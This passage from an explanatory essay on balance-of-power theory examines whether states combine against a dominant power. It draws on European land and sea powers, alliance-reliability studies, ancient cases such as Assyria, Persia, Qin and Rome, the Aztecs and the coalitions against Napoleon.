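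The result fits the arithmetic of the six states facing a hegemon. If the hegemon has strength 9 and each state has strength 3, the hegemon holds a third of the total, and four states must combine to beat it. As its share rises towards a half, five and then all six must join. Real great powers were never so equal, but the example suggests why coalitions would need to grow with the threat.

When the strongest state's share of power was below a third, other quarrels mattered more. In 1756 Austria, France and Russia allied against Prussia, which had the smallest population of the five great powers. Austria wanted to recover Silesia, a rich province that Prussia had seized in 1740, and cared more about that than about France's relative strength. This alliance contradicts the theory that states always combine against the strongest.

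A leading power that crossed the threshold was more likely to face a coalition, but not certain to, and not every great power joined the coalitions that formed. In August 1939, with Germany already in control of Austria and the Czech lands, the Soviet Union signed a pact with Hitler, and it then shared in the partition of Poland. It joined the coalition against Germany only when Germany invaded it in June 1941. The finding shows that strong states do sometimes meet organised resistance, but a threatened state cannot count on help coming in time.

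A count of alliances also shows little about whether the coalitions succeeded. The Grand Alliance fought Louis XIV from 1689 to 1697, but he kept Strasbourg in the peace settlement. A second Grand Alliance fought to keep his grandson off the Spanish throne. Britain opened separate talks with France in 1711, and the settlement of 1713 left the grandson king of Spain, on condition that the French and Spanish crowns never be united. Both alliances limited France, but neither got all it had fought for.

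Five centuries also provide less evidence than they seem to. If a ruler threatens Europe for thirty years, those years are not thirty independent tests of the theory, because the same governments are responding to the same threat. If most of the evidence came from just five bids for dominance, a different outcome in one would change the success rate among them by 20 percentage points. The comparison with weaker leaders makes the result more persuasive than a list of famous wars, but it cannot support a precise probability that the next coalition will form.

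### Navies and the wider world

The pattern reverses at sea. *Balancing on Land and at Sea* (Levy and Thompson, 2010) studies the global maritime system, in which the leading powers competed for overseas trade and sea routes. Portugal led this system in the sixteenth century, followed by the Dutch Republic, Britain and the United States. When one state held a larger share of naval strength, the other great powers formed fewer and smaller coalitions against that state, and they allied with it more often than against it.

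Levy and Thompson attribute the difference to what each kind of leading power wants and can do. A large army next door can occupy a capital and replace a government. A navy can blockade ports, sink merchant ships and seize colonies, but it cannot hold an inland capital such as Vienna or Moscow. Sea powers have also been more interested in access to markets than in taking territory from other great powers. A state that trades with the leading sea power may profit from its protection of the sea lanes, and a state worried about a neighbour's army may want its money and ships, as when Britain financed several of the coalitions against France.

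There were exceptions. France and Spain went to war with Britain during the American Revolution, when Britain had the leading navy, and the Dutch were soon fighting it as well. Britain lost thirteen colonies but remained the leading sea power.

The study also concerns relations among great powers, and weaker peoples experienced the same fleets very differently. The Dutch East India Company conquered much of Java, and its British counterpart took control of Bengal after 1757. Rulers in Paris or Vienna could tolerate a dominant navy partly because the territory it helped to conquer was not theirs. The absence of a great-power coalition against a dominant state is therefore weak evidence that the state is harmless.

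David Blagden challenged the explanation in a 2011 exchange with Levy and Thompson, *Sea Powers, Continental Powers, and Balancing Theory*. He raised three main objections:

- Geography may explain the result. Britain is an island and the United States is an ocean away from the other great powers, and water makes it hard for either to invade them.
- States can respond by arming alone. Germany began building a battle fleet against Britain in 1898 without first finding an ally, and a study of alliances does not count this as balancing.
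- The response need not resemble the threat. A land power can defend itself against a fleet with coastal guns, mines, submarines or missiles, and may need neither a large navy nor a partner.

Levy and Thompson replied by defending their distinction between land and sea powers. The geography of earlier naval leaders gives them some support, since neither Portugal nor the Dutch Republic was an island. Spain took over Portugal in 1580, and French troops overran much of the Dutch Republic in 1672. So a state could lead at sea while stronger armies threatened it on land. But the two longest-lasting leaders, Britain and the United States, had both naval leadership and safety from invasion, and four leaders are too few to separate the effects.

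The other two objections concern what the finding means. The 2010 study tested a claim about coalitions, and states arming on their own do not contradict its answer. But because states can respond to a rival by arming without allies, a shortage of alliances is poor evidence that they accepted the rival's power. Germany's naval programme, for example, was plainly a response to British power, though Germany had no alliance against Britain.

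### The missing alliance against the United States

When the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, the United States had no military equal. Many scholars expected other powers to combine against it. Christopher Layne predicted in 1993 that new great powers would emerge as counterweights, and Kenneth Waltz, the best-known theorist of the balance of power, made a similar forecast. No great powers formed a military alliance against the United States in the years that followed. China and Russia signed a friendship treaty in 2001, but it did not oblige either to defend the other. France, Germany and Russia opposed the 2003 invasion of Iraq through diplomacy.

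Levy and Thompson see no puzzle in the lack of a great-power coalition against the United States, because it leads the maritime system and great powers have seldom combined against leaders of that system. Whether the United States counts as an exception to the European pattern depends on the measure. Judged by its army, it was never a European-style hegemon. In the 2000s it had about half a million active soldiers, while China's ground forces had well over a million. But it accounted for more than a third of the world's military spending.

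Many states also stayed allied with the United States. The average alliance lasts about eleven years, according to an article in the Georgetown Journal of International Affairs, yet American alliances with Japan, South Korea, Australia and the Philippines have outlived the Cold War by three decades. NATO had 16 members in 1991 and has 32 today. States such as Japan and Poland worried more immediately about a strong neighbour's army than about a stronger state across an ocean.

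There are at least two other explanations. William Wohlforth argued in 1999 that the American lead was so large that no coalition could realistically match it. This corresponds to the last row of the six-state example, where the hegemon is as strong as all the others together and no state gains by joining. Layne later admitted that the predictions of the early 1990s had been wrong, but he still believed the reasoning was correct and thought China's rise might gradually confirm it.

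All of these explanations are compatible with thirty years without an alliance, so we can't choose between them from this case alone. If Wohlforth is right, a coalition becomes more likely as the American lead shrinks, whereas if Levy and Thompson are right, the lead matters less than whether the United States begins to threaten the territory of other great powers. Layne's explanation is the hardest to test, because unless he specifies when a coalition should form, anyone can say that a missing one is merely late.

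China's behaviour fits Blagden's objections well. It has built the world's largest navy by number of ships, along with land-based missiles that can strike aircraft carriers far out at sea. That is balancing by arming alone, and some of it is asymmetric. Sceptics of coalitions can fairly point out that the other great powers failed to combine against the strongest after 1991, but no coalition was defeated, because none formed, and it's unclear how many governments wanted one.

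### How often allies keep their promises

An alliance is only useful against a hegemon if its members fight when war comes. Early statistical studies suggested that allies join a state at war only about 25% of the time. Leeds, Long and Mitchell (2000), in *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability*, found this hard to reconcile with the effort leaders put into treaties. They suspected that researchers were counting allies as unreliable for staying out of wars their treaties didn't require them to join. Some pacts require only consultation or neutrality, and others apply only to a particular enemy or region.

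When the United States joined the Southeast Asia Treaty Organization, an anti-communist Cold War alliance, it limited its obligation to cases of communist aggression. It therefore did not break the treaty when it did not fight for Pakistan against India in 1971. When Leeds and colleagues counted only what treaties specifically required, the rate at which states honored their alliances rose to 74.5% for the years 1816 to 1944.

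*Reassessing the Fulfillment of Alliance Commitments in War* (Berkemeier and Fuhrmann, 2018) took the same approach but continued to 2003. Over that longer period, states kept their commitments only 50% of the time. The rate was 66% before 1945 and 22% afterwards. For defence pacts alone, it was 41% over the whole period. The longer period explains most of the gap between the two studies. The rest must come from differences in the lists of wars and the rules for coding them, since 66% is still below the earlier study's 74.5% for roughly the same years.

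*Measuring alliance reliability* (Storm 2023), a report for Norway's defence research institute, gives several reasons to doubt the apparent collapse in alliance reliability after 1945. Its percentages imply that allies kept their promises on 36 of the 59 occasions when a war activated a defence pact before 1945, and on 6 of the 43 occasions from 1945 on. But wars tested 53% of the defence alliances active before 1945 and only 19% of those active afterwards, even though the number of such alliances had grown. The later figure therefore leaves out about four-fifths of the alliances, including NATO.

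The alliances that wars tested may have been the least reliable. A state has more reason to attack if it doubts that the victim's allies will fight, while a credible alliance may never face a war. Because of this selection effect, the share of tested alliances that were honored could be low even if most alliances were reliable.

The numbers also depend on what counts as help. Berkemeier and Fuhrmann count an ally as taking part in a war only if it contributes at least 1,000 troops or suffers at least 100 battle deaths. In 1958, when China shelled islands held by the government in Taiwan, the United States sent warships to escort supply convoys and provided missiles for Taiwan's fighters, and the islands held out. The data nevertheless record a broken American promise. They also record one in the short war between Honduras and El Salvador in 1969, when the United States had defence commitments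 to both sides and could not have fought for one without attacking the other.

Storm also points out that American treaties after 1945 were often vague. Most of the two-country pacts oblige each party to act against the common danger according to its own constitutional processes, without specifying how, when or on what scale. A government can keep such a promise without sending an army. The low figures are therefore weaker evidence of broken promises, though a state that needs an ally's troops may still not get them.

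The newest estimate falls between the two earlier ones. Chiba, Johnson and Leeds (2025), in *What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?*, calculated that members fulfilled about two-thirds of the alliances that wars had invoked over two hundred years. They too found lower reliability after 1945, especially in alliances with many members, but traced that drop to a small number of closely related cases. For example, if members honour 14 of 20 separate alliances invoked by wars, the rate is 70%. One further pact that is invoked in five related wars and fails each time would lower the rate to 56%.

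Even the higher estimates would be troubling for a coalition that needs several members at once. Any four of the six states can defeat the earlier hegemon of strength 10. If only four promise to fight, all of them must keep their word, whereas a coalition of all six can still win if two desert. The table assumes that each state decides independently.

| Chance that each state keeps its promise | Chance of victory if four promise | Chance of victory if six promise |
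|---|---|---|
| 74.5% | 31% | 82% |
| 67% | 20% | 68% |
| 50% | 6% | 34% |
| 41% | 3% | 20% |

Two spare members more than double a coalition's chance of victory in every row, but spare members are also tempted to free-ride.

Real states do not decide independently of one another. One desertion may persuade others that the war is lost, while a state that expects to be the next victim may fight regardless of what its treaty requires. The historical rates also cover all kinds of wars, most of which did not involve a hegemon. They are more useful as a warning against relying on a bare minimum of allies than as a forecast for any particular coalition.

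Leeds (2003), in *Alliance Reliability in Times of War*, found that alliance violations were more common when circumstances had changed since the treaty, and among great powers and states that were not democracies. A coalition against a hegemon usually needs great powers, so it depends heavily on members with a worse record. In a post for the blog Political Violence at a Glance, Nieman and Gibler reported that democracies are no more reliable than other states once researchers account for the dangers around them, and that a risky strategic environment best predicted broken commitments. If that is right, allies are least dependable where a threatened state most needs them, although a risky neighbourhood is not quite the same as a single hegemon that threatens everyone.

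### Was Europe typical?

The best evidence that states combine against a dominant land power comes from Europe, the continent that inspired the theory. Eighteenth-century writers such as David Hume described the balance of power with Europe's recent wars in mind, and later scholars refined the idea using those wars and the ones that followed. A systematic count of European cases still tests the theory, because the famous cases might have turned out to be unusual, but it cannot show that states elsewhere behave the same way.

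Levy and Thompson wrote in 2010 that the theory applied to Europe and "perhaps to some other autonomous continental systems". Nexon reviewed the wider debate in *The Balance of Power in the Balance* and thought that at most a weak version of the theory could be saved. Levy (2022), in *Research Summary*, called it an unsolved puzzle that balancing has blocked hegemony in Europe for about a thousand years while hegemons have emerged in other continental systems. One of his examples is China in the Warring States period, which ended in 221 BC when the kingdom of Qin conquered its last rival.

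## Ancient and non-European state systems

Qin was one of many conquerors who united a region that independent states had once shared. In 2007 nine political scientists and historians published a joint study of such regions. *The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth 2007) contains eight case studies: Assyria and its neighbours, the Greek cities and Persia, Rome's entry into the Greek world, the Roman constitution, ancient India, ancient China, the Americas from 1400 to 1800, and East Asia from 1300 to 1900.

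The study deliberately leaves out modern Europe because more European evidence could not show whether balance-of-power theory holds elsewhere.

The theory claims that states usually respond to a potential hegemon by allying against it or strengthening themselves. It also claims that power therefore normally stays divided among two or more strong states. To test the first claim, the editors defined balancing strictly, counting a state as balancing only if it acted to check the strongest power in the system. A state that joined that power against a local rival was bandwagoning, however threatening the rival was.

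In an article published the same year, Wohlforth and eight colleagues reported that the cases, which cover more than 2,000 years, showed no general tendency toward balance. Kaufman and colleagues wrote in the book that hegemony was the outcome "over and over again". The second claim is therefore not a universal rule. But weak states often did try to combine, and they failed in quite different ways.

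### Assyria, 900 to 600 BC

In the ninth century BC Assyria, a kingdom in what is now northern Iraq, sent its army out almost every year to collect tribute. When Shalmaneser III marched towards the Mediterranean in 853 BC, about a dozen rulers fought him at Qarqar in Syria. Damascus and Hamath led the coalition, Ahab of Israel brought chariots, and an Arab chief brought camels. Shalmaneser claimed a crushing victory, but he had to fight the same allies again in 849, 848 and 845, without subduing them.

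This coalition formed in time and held for at least eight years. It broke up when the king of Damascus died and a usurper took his throne. In 841 the Assyrians besieged Damascus, and Israel's new king paid them tribute instead of helping. Damascus survived the siege. The Assyrians were soon fighting one another, and this infighting did more than any alliance to protect Syria over the next eighty years.

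Tiglath-Pileser III, who became king of Assyria in 745 BC, made defeat much harder to reverse. Earlier kings had often taken tribute and gone home, but he turned conquered kingdoms into provinces, appointed governors and deported many of the inhabitants. His enemies also kept fighting one another. In the 730s Damascus and Israel attacked Judah, apparently to force it into an alliance against Assyria, and Judah's king asked the Assyrians for help. Damascus fell in 732 and Israel's capital about ten years later. Another coalition gathered at Qarqar in 720, and Sargon II destroyed it in a single campaign.

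To the south, Babylon and the kingdom of Elam in south-western Iran fought Assyria together several times, sometimes successfully, but rarely while the western states were also fighting it. By 646 BC the Assyrians had sacked Babylon, invaded Egypt and devastated Elam.

A coalition finally destroyed Assyria. Babylon rebelled in 626, during a struggle over the Assyrian throne, and the Medes of Iran joined the war. Together they took the capital, Nineveh, in 612. Egypt fought on the Assyrian side because it now feared Babylon more. Egypt's fear was justified, as Babylon took over much of the empire and destroyed Jerusalem about twenty-five years after Nineveh fell. Kaufman and colleagues describe this as a general hazard where several states could become hegemons, since a coalition that brings down one may allow another to dominate.

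### The Greek cities and Persia

The Persian Empire, which absorbed Babylon in 539 BC, was larger still. The Greek cities on the coast of Asia Minor revolted against it in 499. Athens sent twenty ships and withdrew them after one campaign. Before the decisive sea battle at Lade in 494, the Persians secretly offered terms to individual cities. Most of the ships from Samos sailed away as the fighting began, others followed, and the revolt collapsed.

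Greek cities formed a league against Xerxes in 481 BC, only about a year before his army invaded mainland Greece. Its members suspended their wars with each other, including one between Athens and the island of Aegina. But the monument they set up after their victory names just 31 cities, out of several hundred in the Greek world. Argos, which hated Sparta, stayed neutral. Thebes and much of Thessaly fought for Persia. The ruler of Syracuse offered a large force if he could command the allies, and sent nothing when they refused.

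The league came closest to breaking after its naval victory at Salamis in 480. A Persian army was still in Greece, and its commander offered Athens self-government and extra territory if it would change sides. Without the Athenian fleet, the others could not have defended the Peloponnese. As in the six-state example where every member was needed, the hegemon had to win over only one. The Athenians refused, but warned the Spartans, who were fortifying the isthmus at Corinth, that Athens could not hold out alone. Sparta then sent its army north, and the allies won at Plataea in 479.

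Persia never invaded mainland Greece again, so the league did contain it, though only at the edge of its empire. Richard Little, who wrote the book's chapter on Persia, found that the Aegean and the Hellespont were an important barrier to Persian expansion. Persia remained the strongest state in the region for almost 150 more years.

For many of the allies, victory over Persia led to domination by Athens. Athens led a second league to carry on the war, forced members to stay when they tried to leave, and moved the common treasury to Athens in 454 BC. Sparta later took Persian money to build a fleet against Athens. By subsidising one Greek coalition against another, Persia regained the Greek cities of Asia Minor, which it had lost fighting a united coalition. The Persian king dictated the peace that returned them in 387 BC.

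### How Qin conquered its rivals

The political scientist Victoria Hui, who wrote the book's chapter on China, had earlier compared China with Europe. *Toward a Dynamic Theory of International Politics* (Hui 2004) found that Chinese states behaved much as the theory expects for more than three centuries. In 656 BC the state of Qi organised an alliance against Chu, the first state to seek dominance. Jin checked Chu again in 632. Wu captured Chu's capital in 506, overreached, and fell to a neighbour in 473. When Wei attacked Zhao and then Han in the middle of the fourth century, Qi intervened both times and defeated Wei. The scholar Qi Haixia, in *Balancing in Ancient China*, also counts the campaigns against Wei and Qi as successful balancing, and asks why the same states could not balance against Qin.

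Part of Hui's answer is internal reform. Qin, on the western edge of the system, was weaker than the other great powers until 356 BC, when it began copying and extending their best measures. It replaced nobles with appointed officials and built an administration that reached individual households. It gave land to every registered man, taxed most of what he produced above subsistence, and could conscript him. Soldiers received land and honours for victories and faced torture or death for desertion.

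Qin then went on the attack. It had started only 11 of the 161 wars involving great powers between 656 and 357 BC. From 356 to 221 BC it started 51 out of 95, and it won 47 of those 51. Other states responded with an alliance only eight times. Qin defeated or broke up five of these alliances, and the three that beat it did not stop its rise.

The other six great powers also wanted territory, and they attacked one another in 27 of the 95 wars. Qin often invaded a state that was already fighting someone else. The strategist Zhang Yi told Qin's king not to worry about a grand alliance, since "even blood brothers fight over money".

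For a long time it was also unclear which state was the main threat. Qi looked more dangerous than Qin until about 288 BC. Qin encouraged the fear of Qi, and in 284 an alliance crushed Qi so thoroughly that it never recovered. This coalition was among the most successful of the period, but it removed the one state that had recently been Qin's equal. It became clear to everyone that Qin was the greater danger only after this war, and by then most of the other states had suffered serious defeats.

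Qin used deception and bribery throughout. In 341 BCE it invited Wei's commander to peace talks and took him prisoner. In 312 BCE it promised Chu 600 *li* of land (a *li* is about half a kilometre) if Chu would abandon its alliance with Qi. Chu abandoned the alliance but received only 6 *li*. Chu's king launched two badly planned campaigns in revenge, and Qi did not intervene. Chu lost 600 *li* of land and two cities.

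Zhao, the strongest state left, made peace with Qin in 279, which let Qin attack Chu without fearing an attack from behind. When Qin turned on Zhao in 262, Zhao held out for two years. Qin then bribed officials at Zhao's court to have Zhao's capable commander dismissed, and won a crushing victory in 260.

Three years later Qin held about half the territory in the system, and Hui judges that the other six states combined could no longer match it. Still, in 247 an alliance led by a general from Wei, the only one against Qin with a unified command, drove Qin's forces back to the Yellow River. Qin then bribed officials in Wei to spread a rumour that the general wanted the throne. His king dismissed him, and the alliance dissolved. Between 230 and 221 Qin conquered the six states one at a time, again paying bribes to prevent a last-minute coalition.

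Chinese states repeatedly formed coalitions in time against earlier contenders, but they did so rarely and late against Qin, and none of those coalitions held together for long. Defeat was extremely deadly even by ancient standards, because Qin killed defeated soldiers in large numbers to keep its rivals from recovering. The Qin dynasty collapsed in 206 BC, but the old states returned only briefly, and the Han dynasty soon rebuilt a single empire using Qin's administrative system.

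### Inviting Rome in

In the Greek world, weak states did find an ally strong enough to stop their enemies. Since about 280 BC three kingdoms had dominated the eastern Mediterranean: Macedon, the Seleucid kingdom in Syria and lands to its east, and Egypt under the Ptolemies. By the end of the century Egypt was collapsing. A rebellion had cut off much of the government's revenue, and the new king was a small child. Philip V of Macedon and the Seleucid king Antiochus III made a pact to destroy the Ptolemaic kingdom and seize its resources.

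Pergamum and Rhodes were bitter rivals, but they allied against Philip. They doubted that they could stop him, and in the autumn of 201 BC they sent envoys to Rome, as did Athens and Egypt. The historian Arthur Eckstein argued in *The Diplomacy of Intervention in the Middle Republic* (2009) that these governments knew their appeal might lead to Roman hegemony, but asked for help anyway because the kings were the more pressing danger.

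Rome was reluctant to come to the rescue. It had just finished a war with Carthage that had cut the number of men available for the army by about a fifth between the 220s and 201, judging by Livy's census figures. The citizens' assembly overwhelmingly rejected the Senate's first proposal for war. The consul Galba then argued that Romans would have to fight Philip in Macedonia now or in Italy later, and the assembly approved the war in a second vote.

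Many historians, including William Harris, regard the envoys' pleas as a pretext. They argue that Roman society depended on yearly warfare and would have found another excuse. Eckstein replies that the threat was real, since inscriptions support the existence of the pact, and that the senators acted against their own financial interests. The war delayed repayment of the state's debts, and most of the private creditors were senators. Their willingness to accept this delay is better evidence of fear than Galba's speech, which Livy composed some two hundred years later. It does not rule out ambition, because a consul who beat Philip would win enormous prestige.

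The appeal to Rome worked at first, whatever the Romans wanted. They defeated Philip in 197, declared the Greek cities free in 196 and took their army home in 194. Egypt lost its Syrian territories but survived. Then Antiochus moved into Greece, and the Romans returned and defeated him too. By the 160s no other state in the Mediterranean could compete with Rome.

All four governments that had asked Rome for help eventually suffered for it. Rome ruined much of Rhodes's trade in the 160s BC after doubting its loyalty. The last king of Pergamum left his kingdom to Rome in 133, a Roman army sacked Athens in 86, and Egypt became a Roman possession in 30. But most of this happened generations later. A Rhodian in 201 who preferred distant Rome to neighbouring Philip was not obviously wrong, since Philip might soon have attacked again.

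### Tlaxcala, Spain and the Aztecs

The Aztecs came to power through a coalition. In 1428 their capital, Tenochtitlan, joined Texcoco and other cities to overthrow Azcapotzalco, which then dominated the Valley of Mexico. Tenochtitlan gradually gained control over its partners, and by 1519 it was taking tribute from hundreds of towns. Tlaxcala, to the east, was still independent, but the Aztecs had surrounded it and cut off its supplies of salt and cotton.

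The Tlaxcalans fought several costly battles against Cortés before becoming his allies. Their loyalty mattered most after the Aztecs routed the Spaniards in the summer of 1520. According to Spanish accounts, Aztec envoys then offered Tlaxcala peace if it would turn against the survivors. One leading commander wanted to accept, but the other rulers overruled him.

More cities changed sides over the next year, including much of Texcoco, while smallpox killed the Aztec ruler and a large part of his people. Tenochtitlan fell in August 1521.

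The coalition with Spain formed early enough to save Tlaxcala from the Aztecs, but Spain then came to rule the whole region, including Tlaxcala, which kept only its own council and some exemptions from tribute. Epidemics and forced labour killed most of the native population within a century.

The Greeks at least knew that Rome was a great power. In 1519 the Tlaxcalans saw a few hundred strangers and could not have known how many ships would follow or what diseases they would carry. A state that chooses allies by comparing their present strength can therefore make a disastrous choice without making an error it could have detected.

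### Why so many balances failed

Kaufman and colleagues expected free riding to slow coalitions, and the cases support this. States far from the danger tend to leave the fighting to those on the frontier, and frontier states that face overwhelming force may submit. Potential allies may also be aggressors themselves. In China, Qin's neighbours avoided the burden of resisting Qin and used the time to take land from one another.

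Uncertainty about which power was the main threat did as much damage. The Chinese states spent decades guarding against Qi instead of Qin, whereas Damascus and Israel knew that Assyria was dangerous. In a region with several ambitious powers, states cannot balance against all of them at once, so a coalition may succeed against the wrong one.

A third difficulty arises after the first conquests and depends on how much strength the conqueror gains from them. In the earlier example, a hegemon of strength 10 faces six neighbours of strength 3. If it conquers two of them and can use all their strength, it rises to 16, and the remaining four, with only 12 between them, cannot defeat it even together. If holding the conquered territories takes as much strength as they yield, the hegemon stays at 10, and the four can still defeat it together, though with difficulty.

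Assyria's provinces and Qin's prefectures used force to extract resources from conquered lands, while Rome relied partly on including outsiders. According to notes by the blogger ahorbinski, Eckstein argued in a 2006 book that Rome was no more warlike than its rivals and gained its advantage by offering outsiders citizenship and other kinds of status, which gave it much larger armies.

European conquerors were long much worse at this. Hui contrasts Qin's methods with those of France and the Habsburgs from the 1490s onwards.

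| What a conqueror needs | Qin | France and the Habsburgs |
|---|---|---|
| Soldiers | National conscription | Mercenaries hired through private contractors |
| Money | Taxes that its own officials imposed on households | Loans, and private collectors for ordinary taxes |
| Officials | Appointment by merit | Sale of public offices |

The European methods raised armies quickly, but at the expense of future revenue. Unpaid mercenaries mutinied, and kings close to bankruptcy could rarely hold what they had won. If Hui is right, Europe stayed divided partly because its would-be conquerors were inefficient. Levy and Thompson's finding that coalitions formed against strong land powers still stands, but those coalitions would then be only part of the explanation.

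Weaker states could in principle have copied Qin's reforms, as the theory predicts, and most had adopted parts of them. But reform takes time and threatens powerful people at home. By the time the danger was plain, a state that had just lost its army and half its land was poorly placed to start.

The size of the system also matters. An expanding empire meets peoples previously outside its politics, who may organise their own states to resist it. Kaufman and colleagues credit the arrival of Russia and the United States with repeatedly restoring the balance among Europe's great powers. Qin's rivals had no comparable outsider to call on. But a newcomer stronger than the states that welcome it can also end a balance, as Rome and Spain did. Geography had no consistent effect. The sea hindered Persia, while Rome used the Mediterranean as one of its main supply routes.

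### How much the cases can prove

In a 2009 review of four books on balancing, Nexon concluded that balances of power are not the natural condition of international politics. He proposed distinguishing three things that scholars had conflated: the theory that a world without a central authority produces balances of power, explanations of why power is evenly spread at a given time, and explanations of why particular states balance.

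Nexon argued in *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?* (2009), a post on the blog Duck of Minerva, that to survive, the weak version of the theory would have to drop its prediction about outcomes, leaving only the claim that states feel pressure to resist a rising power. That claim fits Assyria, Greece and China well. But Nexon pointed out that relative power also shapes what states do in rival theories, including those that predict hegemony, so little about the weak version is distinctive.

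The wider finding warrants caution because it rests on only eight cases, three of which concern Greece or Rome. Historians are also more likely to study regions that ended in a great empire than regions that stayed divided. Burma, Siam and their neighbours, for instance, fought for centuries without any one of them keeping control of the rest.

A hegemony does not always mean that a coalition failed. In East Asia, Ming China ranked above Korea and Vietnam, and David Kang, who wrote that chapter, attributes the region's stability to trade and Chinese identity as well as Chinese strength. If Korea's rulers accepted that order, the lack of an alliance against China is not a failure of coalitions, any more than the lack of one against the United States is.

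The ancient sources are thin and often come from the winners. One of Shalmaneser's inscriptions gives 14,000 enemy dead at Qarqar, later ones give as many as 29,000, and no account by his opponents survives. Polybius's description of the Greek envoys in Rome is lost. China's written record is unusually full, but Hui's figures leave out wars between states that had lost their great-power rank, so they understate how much Qin's victims fought one another.

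In the book's last chapter, Kaufman and colleagues count the decades in which each system had one dominant power, two, or several. This measures how long power stayed divided, which can give a very different impression from how a system ended. By Hui's dates, the Chinese system lasted 435 years, and Qin held half its territory only in the last 36. For more than nine-tenths of that time, no state was in a position to conquer all the others. Most rulers who relied on the balance died with their kingdoms still independent, though a single success is enough to end the balance if the conqueror can absorb what he takes.

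## The coalitions against Napoleon and the peace of 1815

Napoleon came closer than any European ruler before him to repeating what Qin had done. From 1793 France had national conscription, which, according to Hui, earlier conquerors in Europe had lacked. Under Napoleon, France also drew soldiers and money from the countries it defeated. About half of the army he sent into Russia in 1812 came from outside France.

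Less than two years after that invasion began, a coalition forced Napoleon from the throne. Sceptics of coalitions can point out that France had been at war with its neighbours since April 1792, that five coalitions broke up before one succeeded, and that several million people died. Defenders can point out that the same states kept going back to war against him, and that after 1815 France never again came close to dominating Europe.

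### Five failures and two successes

| Coalition | Main members | How it ended | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, 1792–97 | Austria, Prussia, Britain, Spain, Dutch Republic | Prussia and Spain made separate peaces in 1795, and France overran the Dutch. Austria, beaten in Italy, made peace in 1797 and received Venice | France kept Belgium and dominated northern Italy |
| Second, 1798–1802 | Britain, Austria, Russia, Ottoman Empire | Russia quarrelled with its allies and left. Austria made peace after defeats at Marengo and Hohenlinden, and Britain followed | France kept its gains |
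| Third, 1805 | Britain, Austria, Russia, Sweden | Austria made peace after Austerlitz, and the Russian army went home | France reorganised western Germany |
| Fourth, 1806–07 | Prussia, Russia, Britain, Saxony | Prussia collapsed after Jena, and Saxony changed sides. Russia lost at Friedland and became France's ally | Prussia lost nearly half its subjects |
| Fifth, 1809 | Austria, Britain | Austria lost at Wagram and ceded territory. By 1812 it was supplying troops to Napoleon | French power reached its peak |
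| Sixth, 1813–14 | Russia, Britain, Prussia, Austria, Sweden | It held | Napoleon abdicated |
| Seventh, 1815 | Britain, Prussia, Austria, Russia | It held | Napoleon lost at Waterloo and abdicated again |

Britain belonged to all seven coalitions, Austria to six, Russia to five and Prussia to four. But before 1813, at least one of the three continental powers was always missing. No Russian army fought in the First Coalition. Prussia stayed out of the Second and Third, and Austria, recovering from defeat, stayed out of the Fourth. In 1809 Austria fought without Russia or Prussia.

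Prussia nearly joined the coalition in 1805. In November it promised the tsar that it would enter the war if Napoleon rejected its terms. Its envoy had not yet delivered them when Napoleon won at Austerlitz on 2 December. Two weeks later the envoy signed an alliance with France in return for Hanover, a German territory that belonged to the British king. The following summer Napoleon offered Hanover back to Britain in peace talks. Prussia then went to war against France, but Austria was out of action and the Russian army was still far away.

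Other bribes proved just as unreliable, as Powell's models would predict. Austria had to give up Venice in 1805, eight years after receiving it.

### What changed in 1813 and 1814

Napoleon sent roughly 600,000 men into Russia in 1812, counting reinforcements, and lost most of them, though historians disagree about the exact numbers. He raised a new army within months. He could not replace his horses as quickly, so he lacked the cavalry to destroy the armies he beat in the spring of 1813.

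Prussia changed sides in March 1813. Austria joined the allies in August, after Napoleon had rejected its peace terms. Bavaria, a French ally since 1805, deserted him in early October after Austria promised to respect its sovereignty. Later that month the allies beat him at Leipzig with far larger forces.

Britain also paid its allies more as the wars went on. Whiteneck (2001), in *Long-term bandwagoning and short-term balancing*, puts British subsidies at £9.5 million from 1793 to 1802 and £23.25 million from 1803 to 1812, so the yearly average rose from just under £1 million to about £2.3 million. Britain promised £5 million for 1814 alone.

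The coalition could still have broken up. Napoleon won several battles in February 1814 while allied diplomats were negotiating with his envoy. According to Cannon, in *Chaumont, treaty of*, the British foreign secretary, Castlereagh, worried that Napoleon would make a separate peace with one of the eastern powers. Castlereagh's answer was the Treaty of Chaumont, dated 1 March 1814. The text in Hansard, the record of debates in the British Parliament, contains these main terms:

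- Britain, Austria, Russia and Prussia would each keep 150,000 men in the field, not counting garrisons.
- None of them would negotiate or make peace with France separately.
- Britain would pay the £5 million in monthly instalments, divided equally among the other three.
- If France attacked one of them after the peace, each of the others would send 60,000 men within two months.
- The defensive alliance would last twenty years, and the four would discuss an extension three years before it ended.

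Some of the lesser articles dealt with practical reasons for mistrust. Each government could post officers to the allied headquarters to report home on the campaign. Britain, which had a small army, could meet its obligation of 60,000 men by hiring foreign troops or by paying £20 a year for each foot soldier and £30 for each cavalryman. Paying for the full contingent of 50,000 infantry and 10,000 cavalry would have cost it £1.3 million a year. Britain also paid its allies monthly, so it could stop paying one that deserted.

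The Treaty of Chaumont named its members, like the agreement in the six-state example, and added quotas that each ally could check. But it came too late to explain much of the victory. The allies already had about twice as many troops as France, and they entered Paris on 31 March.

In January 1815 the victors were quarrelling so badly over Poland and Saxony that Britain and Austria signed a secret alliance with defeated France against Russia and Prussia. Then Napoleon escaped from Elba. On 25 March, five days after he reached Paris, the four allies renewed the promise they had made at Chaumont a year earlier to provide 150,000 men each. British, Dutch, German and Prussian troops beat him at Waterloo in June, before most of the Austrians and Russians could arrive. The allies kept their promises once their common enemy had returned, but the January quarrel suggests that those promises would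 have been much less reliable without him.

### Did states balance against Napoleon?

Rosecrance and Lo (1996) argue in *Balancing, Stability, and War* that states did not balance against Napoleonic France until 1813, even though seven coalitions formed against France in 23 years. They consider the French threat at least as great as the Soviet threat after 1945, which states did balance against, so they think the difference needs a new explanation. According to Whiteneck, their explanation is that Napoleon offered gains to states that stayed out of coalitions, while each victory made his threats against the others more believable.

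The historian Paul Schroeder reached a similar view from a survey of three centuries. He found that threatened states often hid, for example by declaring neutrality, or joined the stronger side. Elman, Elman and Schroeder (1995) debated what follows from this in *History vs. Neo-realism*. The two Elmans, both political scientists, defended the wider theory that states respond rationally to outside dangers, arguing that hiding and joining the stronger side can also be rational. Schroeder replied that a theory compatible with every kind of behaviour explains none of it. They disagreed less about whether coalitions form, because the Elmans accepted his evidence that states balance less often than Waltz's version of the theory predicts.

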